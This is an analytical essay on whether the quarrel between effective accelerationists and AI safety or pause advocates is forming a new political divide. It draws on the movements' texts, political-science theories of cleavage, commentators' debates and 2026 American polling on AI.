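# Accelerationists and AI safety advocates: a new political divide?

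## The two camps and the test of a political divide

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022 and holds that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. AI safety advocates want binding limits or safeguards because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The strictest, known as pause advocates, want companies to temporarily stop developing the most powerful systems. The two sides became open opponents in 2023. Some writers have since described their dispute as the start of a political divide that cuts across left and right. Others see it as a dispute among technologists, donors and commentators that the existing parties will soon take over. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

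### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism had a name before it had a doctrine. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Some of the first replies, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. The name combined effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which much of the early worry about AI catastrophe developed, with accelerationism, a school of thought around the philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a form of intelligence.

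Verdon and a second pseudonymous writer supplied the reasoning two months later. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the physics of systems that take in energy from outside, and in particular from a theorem of Gavin Crooks. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

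P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process becomes exponentially less likely to reverse as it dissipates more energy. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favors futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy (energy that can do work) and turning it into entropy. In their account, life does this by copying itself, and intelligence speeds it up by finding patterns that lead to resources. They see companies and states as larger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism as the intelligence that moves resources to the most useful of them.

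One accelerationist argument against regulation draws on a theorem in genetics. Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. If economic usefulness behaves like fitness, a government that narrows the range of experiments slows improvement. Accelerationists also argue that regulators' models are far too simple for a chaotic society, and that a hierarchy breaks down when the people at the top are corrupt or badly informed. They would rather let markets find the uses of a new technology. Jezos and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe", and they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence.

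The physics supports much less than this. Crooks's relation compares a process with its reverse and does not rank a civilization's possible futures. Thermodynamics also gives no reason to hurry, because it determines the direction of a reaction but not its speed, which depends on kinetics. Even if the universe did favor growth, nobody would be obliged to help it. A reader commenting on the post made this point by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body will one day feed other living things. The argument against central control does not need the physics. Friedrich Hayek had made a version of it decades earlier, and it is the part that spread most widely.

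It spread mostly through Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the head of a list of "patron saints" that also includes Hayek, Land and Ada Lovelace. He argues that growth can come only from population, natural resources or technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so deaths that result from slowing it are "a form of murder". Unlike Verdon, he describes machines as working for people and does not suggest that they might rightly replace them.

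The manifesto has a section on enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralization waged under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "Precautionary Principle". His list of enemies also includes socialism, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (when an industry comes to control its regulators).

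Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is not political in the ordinary sense. Techno-optimists are "not necessarily left wing, although some of us are", he writes, and he says the same of the right. Meyer's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023) rejected this disclaimer the day after the manifesto appeared, and most of the enemies the manifesto names are usual targets of the free-market right. But some early supporters were not on the free-market right. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan. Xenogothic, an accelerationist of the older school, found Tan's post amusing and treated it in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as an admission that e/acc had been a centrist project all along. Andreessen's firm later put money into elections as a founding donor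 of a super PAC, a US campaign group that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC started with more than $100 million, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

Many people want faster AI development and oppose most limits on it but have never used the e/acc label. The term "accelerationists" includes them too. In 2026, Verdon was still arguing against a pause and accusing "doomers" of centralizing power, judging by the chapter list of his interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu (Hsu, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*).

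### The pause letter and PauseAI

The other camp's best-known text, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared seven months before the manifesto. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it as an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The demand was narrow, since other AI research could continue. Meanwhile, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and governments would start building regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power.

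More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter calling for a pause. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors within days. They also conceded that somebody had maliciously added false names and that not every real signatory agreed with the whole text. They answered the complaint that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the computation used in training was a fair proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

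No major laboratory paused. FLI's 2025 statement, which has about 134,000 signatures, goes further than a six-month pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

PauseAI grew out of the letter. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, beginning with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the letter inspired the group's name and that FLI is now its largest single funder. PauseAI (2024) wanted no training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It now demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, secured by a binding treaty with verification and a standing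 body to enforce it.

PauseAI's methods are conventional. Its *Legal Information* sets out a 2026 plan to recruit and train volunteers, inform the public, hold protests and give small grants. PauseAI refuses to break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown out two activists who wanted illegal civil disobedience; they later founded a rival group, Stop AI. In April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, but PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that talk of imminent extinction radicalizes young followers even without calls for violence, while Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against grouping people who want a pause with people who want to destroy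 technology.

PauseAI has an organized presence in more than 15 countries, has thousands of supporters and volunteers, and has spent about $600,000 since 2023, according to insiders da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. *Local Group Leader*, a volunteer advertisement, lists PauseAI US as active in 20 cities. This is tiny for a group that wants a world treaty. Da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026, but volunteers were still at work at the end of that month. One of them, in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, is a Leicester student who has suspended her astrophysics degree because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. In late November, Gates (2026) still described such groups as very underfunded in *AI safety grassroots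 work needs funding and volunteers*.

Similar demands now come from outside the organization. A nationwide protest in October 2026 called for a freeze on rapid AI development, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered it outside OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Some of these allies are closer to AI populists, who oppose AI companies mainly over jobs, electricity bills, data centers and concentrated power. Da Rui and Fournes are uneasy about these alliances. They want the movement to stay focused on catastrophic risk, and they say one of the main objections to their own strategy is that the movement could drift into general anti-AI sentiment.

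### What they disagree about

Neither camp writes its position as a formula, but one helps to separate the points in dispute. A pause is worth having if

(p − p′) × L > D + C

where p is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, p′ the probability with one, L the loss if it happens, D the benefit that people forgo through delay, and C the expected harm from giving somebody the power to enforce the pause.

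The texts give fewer numbers for p than one might expect. The FLI letter gives none. It says that not even the developers can understand or reliably control their systems, and concludes that developers should have to show safety first. Andreessen puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a technology, and blames the Precautionary Principle for blocking civilian nuclear power. FLI has its own precedents, such as the limits on human cloning and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists restricted some experiments with recombinant DNA before the field went on to flourish. I doubt that either history settles much, since the two camps disagree about whether AI is more like a reactor or an engineered microbe.

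Verdon also treats the size of L as an open question. He and bayeslord expect later generations to regard attachment to the human form much as people now regard the belief that the sun goes round the earth. On this view, a future that belongs to machines need not count as a loss.

The harm from delay, D, depends heavily on which pause is proposed. Andreessen measures it in lives. FLI staff replied that people would keep the benefits of existing AI, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The second reply does not support PauseAI's proposal, because that pause has no end date. PauseAI concedes that countries will not hold back for long while their rivals continue, so it wants a treaty. The case for a long pause is therefore only as strong as the prospects for a treaty.

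On C, both camps fear concentrated power but look for it in different places. The FLI letter objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Accelerationists answer that a state able to police every large training run would be more dangerous than any company, and that regulation tends to entrench the biggest firms. This disagreement has the most obvious links to ordinary politics, and it leaves room for people who belong to neither camp. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that technology can make the future much better, but denies that the profit motive alone will lead to the right technologies. He wants people to choose the direction deliberately.

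### An earlier prediction

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis described two such camps long before either existed. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that whether to build "artilects" would be the dominant question in world politics in the twenty-first century. Artilects would be godlike machines, far more intelligent than any human. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in the evolution of intelligence. "Terrans" would oppose them because a superior species might exterminate humanity. De Garis expected the Terrans to strike before it was too late, starting a war that would kill billions.

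Verdon's talk of spreading intelligence to the stars is close to Cosmism, and fear of extinction does drive the pause advocates. Beyond that, the resemblance to de Garis's two camps weakens. Andreessen wants machines that serve people, which does not fit Cosmism well, and PauseAI expels people for proposing to break the law. De Garis also wrote little about the issues that concern AI populists. His boldest claim was that the AI question would push other political conflicts aside, and two camps with opposite manifestos are weak evidence for that.

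### What would count as a political divide

In *Identity, Competition and Electoral Availability* (1990), the political scientists Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair reserved the term "cleavage" for a lasting divide with three elements. First, it has a social base, meaning that the two sides differ in some settled trait such as class, religion or region. Second, the people on each side share an identity and values. Third, organizations such as parties, unions or churches represent each side and keep the conflict going between elections. Class had all three elements in twentieth-century Europe, where industrial workers saw themselves as working class and had unions and labor parties to represent them.

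Applied to AI, the first test is whether occupation, education, religion or a similar trait predicts which side people take, beyond what their party already predicts. The second is whether people identify with a side. Some elites (donors, officials, activists and commentators) plainly do, and Studio Dirt lists many online labels, including "doomers", "decels" and "safetycels". It is less clear that ordinary voters identify with one. On the third test, both camps have organizations, but da Rui and Fournes admit that policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". They recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them in Brussels and asked for more public support. It is unusual for a cleavage to start with an organization that is still looking for its social base.

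Abortion in the United States illustrates the other terms. Around 1970 the issue was cross-cutting, meaning that it split each party instead of separating one from the other. Ronald Reagan, as Republican governor of California, signed a 1967 law that widened access to abortion, while the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy wrote against abortion on demand in 1971. Over the next two decades, activists and candidates sorted themselves by party until opposition to abortion was a Republican position and support for abortion rights a Democratic one. This is absorption, in which a new issue becomes one more position of an existing party. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and it can change while opinions stay the same. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the issue became more important to many voters' choices, though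 their views on abortion had changed much less.

The anti-abortion movement also shows that a divide can meet all three of Bartolini and Mair's tests without changing the party system. The movement had churches behind it, a strong identity and permanent organizations, yet the Republican Party absorbed it. The same could happen to an AI movement. AI would reorganize party competition only if the divide stayed cross-cutting and became important enough for voters to put it ahead of their party.

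## Three readings of the quarrel

The political scientist Kyle Saunders says AI already splits both American parties, at least among the people who run and fund them. The economist Arnold Kling thinks it will end up as one more Democratic cause. Other writers object that there are more than two sides, since people who want to restrain AI companies often want quite different things.

### A line across both parties

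Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, borrows a chart from two other political scientists, Jennifer Victor and Scott McClurg. The horizontal axis is economic, from redistribution on the left to free markets on the right, and the vertical axis is social, with liberals at the top and conservatives at the bottom. Saunders draws the line that best separates Democrats from Republicans on this chart and follows it from 1960 to 2024.

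In 1960 the line was nearly vertical. The parties disagreed mainly about economics, so a socially conservative worker could vote Democratic without much discomfort. The line then turned clockwise as the religious right organized and cultural questions became more important. By 2024 it was almost flat, with a college-educated, socially liberal party above it and a less educated, socially conservative one below. Saunders writes that education now predicts a voter's side better than income, race or religion does. He warns against taking the ninety-degree turn literally, because nobody estimated the angle from data.

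He then adds a second line for AI, at right angles to the party line, with opponents of AI on the left and supporters on the right. The two lines make four groups:

| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic side | "Liberals", such as Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders | "Cosmopolitans", such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and New York state legislator Alex Bores |
| Republican side | "Populists", such as Senator Josh Hawley and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon | "Conservatives", such as Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk |

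The strongest evidence for this map is the similarity between opponents of AI who agree on little else. Warren and Hawley both attack the power of large technology companies, their surveillance of users and the threat to jobs. Saunders thinks the resemblance is mostly rhetorical. He groups Warren with Lina Khan, who fought mergers when she ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, while Hawley has concentrated on TikTok and on the law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

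By August 2026 there were more cases. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer. The group organized protests against data centers, which the Trump administration was promoting. Democrats also disagreed in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on data centers and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez wanted a longer one. Progressives in Congress were looking for libertarian Republicans to work with on AI surveillance. The Republican rebels may be weak, however. Conservative outlets disowned Humans First, and people close to the administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House.

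Saunders draws the AI divide at right angles to a flat party line, which makes it vertical, as the party line was in 1960. Taken at face value, the chart shows an old argument about markets and redistribution returning in a new form. Saunders partly anticipates this objection, replying that the older fight between business-friendly and labor Democrats stayed inside one party, whereas AI puts part of the labor left and part of the populist right on the same side.

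Even in Saunders's account, a politician's party partly predicts their view of AI, so the AI divide is not at a true right angle to the party divide. He calls the pro-AI Democrats a minority among their party's policy elite, and says that pro-AI Republicans direct most federal AI policy. If views on AI aligned further with party, a cross-cutting issue would become a partisan one.

Supporters of AI have described the divide in a similar way. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that a pro-AI majority has to come from both parties because AI "does not divide the country the way most issues do". It uses polling by Echelon Insights, which sorted Americans into seven "tribes" by their views of 13 industries. Two tribes that like AI, one of them largely Republican, make up 30 percent of voters. Adding a college-educated, center-left tribe that is only slightly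 negative about AI brings the total to 42 percent. To reach a majority, the coalition would need everyone in these three tribes and nearly half of "Passive Youth", a skeptical group that makes up 18 percent. City Journal proposes to win over this group with "diffusionism", a program to put AI tools into as many hands as possible so that small firms and inexperienced workers gain most.

These tribes are weaker evidence of a cleavage than they seem. Echelon grouped people by their opinions, so members of a tribe will naturally hold similar opinions, but this does not show that they share a social base. Commentators also disagree about which divide cuts across the parties. Noema's *A New Political Compass* places it between technologists and environmentalists, and finds both groups in the MAGA movement and on the left.

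### One more Democratic cause

Kling takes a different view of voters in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*. He thinks most people have no political identity of their own, only a social identity from which their politics follow. In 1960, he writes, Irish, Italian, Jewish and Black voters in northern cities were Democrats as members of ethnic groups and did not think of themselves as labor opposing capital.

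Kling thinks the identity that matters for AI is having a college degree. Since ChatGPT appeared, it has been harder to say what a degree is worth, and many graduates have responded by attacking AI however they can. He thinks the issue is salient only to the college-educated core of the Democratic Party, where opposition to AI joins what he calls the "Omnicause", a bundle that already includes opposition to Trump, to the immigration agency ICE and to Israel. He expects Democrats who favor AI to be too weak to remove opposition to it from the bundle, and he sees no large Republican group that cares as much about the issue. On this account, AI changes Democrats' beliefs but not the party's membership.

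Party strategy supports the same conclusion. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that an anti-AI position is attractive to Democrats because they can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to big tech. Republicans would find it harder to adopt, since it would break the alliance between the party's technology donors and its populists. Workers may already be starting to divide by party. *The Politics of AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes party differences in AI use mostly to people's jobs and skills. But it found a partisan gap in the fear of losing a job to AI in early 2026, having detected none through 2025.

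Kling's explanation, which rests on college degrees, is weaker than his conclusion. Saunders points out that older, white Democrats account for much of their party's hostility to AI, while younger and better-educated Democrats are slightly more favorable. If worry about the value of a degree were the main cause, one would expect the younger and better-educated group to be more hostile. City Journal's center-left tribe is also college-educated, and it is close to neutral. Democrats may instead dislike AI because they dislike Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, who are among the best-known owners of AI companies. This simpler cause would still make AI a partisan issue, perhaps faster than Kling's mechanism would.

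Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, concedes most of this. He had written in January 2026 that AI would activate existing divides and probably not create new ones, and he admits that his later headline about AI cutting the party divide in two overstated the case. He now agrees that existing coalitions are absorbing the issue among the general public. But he still thinks the dispute among elites, meaning donors, staff and policy experts, is real and new. Hoffman and Sanders, for example, are on the same side of the party line but far apart on AI.

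Saunders sees two ways for the elite split to reach voters. One is the threat to college degrees, which he considers hard to compromise on because it concerns people's identity. The other is the electricity bill. People near a planned data center may pay more for power and water while a distant company profits, and he thinks this grievance has so far moved rural Republicans more than educated Democrats. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half their city council over a data center.

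### What would decide between them

Kling and Saunders both make predictions. Kling predicts that anybody who speaks up for AI at the 2028 Democratic convention "will be booed out of the hall". He expects Republicans at their convention to listen to either side without much cheering or booing.

Saunders takes a condition from the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, who distinguishes in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* between anxiety about AI and a backlash, meaning concrete demands for punitive policies. Hall predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. He calls the number arbitrary, but it has a basis in recent estimates, which suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Two points would have been enough to beat Trump in 2024.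 The effect could reach well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to neighbors and people like themselves.

Hall admits that these estimates come from ordinary downturns, when output falls as unemployment rises. The AI companies are forecasting job losses during a boom, and nobody knows how voters would react to that. Saunders adds that a real downturn would have several plausible causes, such as interest rates and tariffs, so politicians would fight over whether AI was to blame.

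The other trigger, a spreading revolt over electricity bills, does not depend on unemployment. Hall saw no real backlash in May 2026, partly because state legislation on AI and work was modest. New York's pause on data centers followed within months, and its supporters talked more about small towns and costs than about layoffs. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 15* that the journalist Matthew Yglesias doubts such fights are about AI at all and sees them as the usual local resistance to any large construction project. One test would be whether people who fight a data center also support limits on AI unrelated to land or electricity.

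Saunders says he would be proved wrong if either trigger occurred and voters still did not sort themselves by their views of AI within an election or two. That would mean the divide was never real and he had oversold "a donor-class spat".

These tests are ambiguous because Kling and Saunders would read the same result differently. If Democratic delegates boo a pro-AI speaker in 2028, Kling will have been right that hostility to AI became a Democratic position, but Saunders would take the booing as a sign that his divide had reached the mass level. Hall's mechanism has the same ambiguity, because voters who punish the president's party for unemployment usually move to the other major party. That would count as absorption, since they would be sorting by AI and by party at once.

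The Republican half of Kling's forecast is therefore more useful. A cross-cutting divide requires Republicans who oppose AI companies strongly enough to fight their own leaders, and who keep fighting them after a Democratic candidate takes up the issue. If these Republicans drop the issue or change parties, the divide over AI will run between the parties rather than within them.

### More than two sides

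Observers counted more than two camps early on. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* suggested telling them apart by vocabulary, since some people describe the dangers of AI in terms of safety and others in terms of ethics, security or economics. The most detailed recent classification has six factions. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, names them as follows:

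- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants a single federal law to override state rules. It is the closest match to the accelerationists.
- AI Safety corresponds to the AI safety advocates.
- AI Ethics concentrates on bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists, mostly on the left, object to the people who control AI more than to the technology.
- MAGA Populists worry about children and big tech, and have turned against data centers.
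- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

AI populists in the broader sense include people from both of Gage's populist factions, and those on the right have some concerns of their own. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes skeptics who worry about families and local communities as well as displaced workers, and want to limit children's access to chatbots.

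The factions also use the same words to mean different things. An earlier edition of Gage's guide notes that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children, while the Tech Right sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture. Safety advocates use "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Two politicians can therefore both promise safe and accountable AI but vote for unrelated bills.

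Each faction is also divided internally. Some safety advocates want to shut down advanced AI development, while others work with or for Anthropic, a company that builds it. Construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring, so they resist the moratorium that many AI populists favor.

The difference between AI populists and safety advocates is the main problem for the idea of a single anti-AI camp. It showed in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in spring 2026. Their bill would ban new data centers until Congress had passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticized the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective". The bill would restrict exports to stop development from moving abroad, but it had no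 path to an international treaty, which is central to PauseAI's plan. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when he presented the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

Transformer calls safety advocates "a very junior partner" in this coalition, because labor and environmental groups have more members and more lobbyists. Safety advocates and their partners also distrust each other. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of being too cozy with AI development. In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates ended up opposing progressives who gave little weight to catastrophic risk.

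Accelerationists and pause advocates argue about whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk, while AI populists also want to know who will receive the benefits. If a data center paid for its own power, employed local people and shared its profits with the public, many AI populists would have little left to object to, but a pause advocate would still want to know what was being trained inside. If three companies developed advanced AI under strict government testing, and it proved safe but put millions of people out of work, safety advocates would have most of what they asked for, but AI populists would regard it as a disaster.

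The two groups can still vote together, though the alliance can be uncomfortable. In *Conflicted on AI Politics*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who writes as jefftk, rejects common complaints about AI replacing artists and automating work, and thinks automation is good overall. But he agrees with the people who make those complaints that AI development should be slower, and he is torn about whether to join them.

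*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides the field differently, by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the pace at which organizations change. Many AI executives take AI's power seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI itself because they also expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside. Accelerationists and pause advocates can therefore share a quadrant. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to keep AI from disrupting them.

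Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both questions seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the skeptic's point but ask how to speed up trials without defeating their purpose. They also want society to prepare for failures rather than rely mainly on making AI models behave well.

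This chart helps explain why accelerationists and pause advocates sound alike when they describe the future. It is less useful for predicting alliances, because people who make the same forecast can want opposite laws, and governments have to choose between those laws. The chart also introduces its creators' new research organization, which gives them a reason to show an attractive position that no one else holds.

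### Bores, Musk and the AI line

Saunders's placement of Bores and Musk shows the problem with sorting people only as for or against AI. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers. When he announced his run for Congress in 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called him an AI safety champion and predicted that the industry's super PACs would target him. They did, and the network that spent against him had $25 million from Andreessen. Saunders puts both men on the pro-AI side.

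Bores arguably belongs there too. Saunders cites Bores's AI Dividend bill, which would share the gains from AI and so presupposes them. Hall judged Bores's proposals considerably milder than ideas OpenAI and Anthropic had floated themselves. Bores wants AI to go ahead under rules, so he supports AI but opposes the accelerationists.

Musk is a difficult case for a different reason. He signed the pause letter in 2023. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Musk then built his own AI company and spent about $300 million to help elect Trump. Saunders places him among the accelerationist investors around the administration. That describes his alliances in May 2026 well enough, but it was a poor guide to what he would say about the speed of AI, because he has since asked for a slowdown.

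"For or against AI" is therefore a different axis from "accelerate or make safe". The first is about whether someone wants AI widely built and used, and the second is about whether they want binding limits on the most powerful systems. Andreessen wants AI widely built and used without such limits. Bores wants both wide use and limits, and so broadly does Anthropic, which may be why Saunders could not fit the company comfortably into any of his four groups. Sanders is hostile to the industry and also wants limits because of catastrophic risk. A homeowner who opposes a data center because of her electricity bill may have no view on the most powerful systems.

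Saunders's single line works better for particular votes, because everyone has to support or oppose a bill, but the sides change from bill to bill. When Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI, Warren and Sanders opposed the attempt alongside Bannon and Hawley, and safety advocates could join them. A ban on data centers would divide that coalition, since some safety advocates consider it the wrong tool. For the same reason, a survey of whether people like AI cannot show whether they would side with Andreessen or with PauseAI.

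## Do voters divide this way?

The polling center AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too fast", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 22 points. The margin of error was 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin for the difference is √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.4 points. The true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points. Even so, majorities of both parties gave the same answer, which does not happen on an issue that divides voters by party, such as abortion. But the Republican majority is thin enough that it could be due to sampling error.

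The 8 percent is bad news for accelerationists, and it may be too high. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so people without a firm view mostly picked one anyway. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16 percent were unsure and 2 percent said "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 1 percent around the start of June. But accelerationists don't need the public to want faster progress, as long as enough people oppose a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 percent in the AP-NORC poll called the pace about right. AI was advancing very quickly by then, so people content with that pace have little reason to support a pause.

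YouGov's party gap was also much smaller, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying "too quickly". Over the following months, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, citing China. If Republicans adopted his view, the Republican share should have fallen while the Democratic share stayed about the same, which is roughly how the two polls differ. This is weak evidence of a trend because the pollsters used different samples and answer options.

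### Where the parties agree and disagree

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on either. More Republicans than Democrats considered economic growth and competition with other countries important, while more Democrats worried about environmental harm.

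Other surveys show a similar mixture. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March, and in June Pew Research Center (2026) asked about American leadership in AI.

| Percentage who say that | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | Labow |
| the government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
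| the government has done too much to regulate AI | 9 | 7 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| they oppose new data centers in their area | 57 | 38 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will be good for medical research | 56 | 59 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| being the AI leader is important | 34 | 54 | Pew Research Center |

Republicans also like AI more than Democrats do. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53 percent of Republicans viewed it favorably, while 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavorably.

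Competition with China is the accelerationists' best argument with voters, though its strength depends on how the question is worded. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. That question did not state a downside to careful development. In May 2026, POLITICO's *Poll* did, asking people to choose between making AI safe even if China moves faster and beating China even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who do not identify with MAGA, 54 percent chose safety, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42 to 42. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent of respondents in POLITICO's September poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on slowing down if that meant falling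 behind.

Many voters support racing China, but few of them want to leave the AI companies alone. Only 13 percent of Trump voters in the May poll wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were not accepting that having no regulation is best. He also thought Americans did not want to shut AI down.

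### How much voters care

Opinions this lopsided can still have little effect on elections if voters care more about other things. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

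About 2 percent of voters both thought AI would probably kill everyone and listed it as a top issue. Another quarter expected extinction but did not list AI. People who expected extinction were only slightly more likely than other voters to list AI, at about one in fourteen compared with about one in eighteen.

Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. People can also easily agree with a pollster about extinction without having thought much about it. The share who agree varies with the wording, from 27 percent for "likely" to 63 percent for "a real possibility".

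In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The issue seemed to matter far more in the November exit polls, where more than half of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

Most of this difference probably comes from the questions. A voter can pick only one most important issue but can call prices, immigration and data centers all major factors. A few weeks is also a short time for opinion to change so much, and AI still ranked low after the election. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

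The subject of the question matters too. The Argument asked about AI in general, whereas the exit polls covered data centers, which many people associate with their electricity bills. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, compared three Election Day surveys and concluded that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. If so, many people who called data centers a major factor were also responding to the cost of living.

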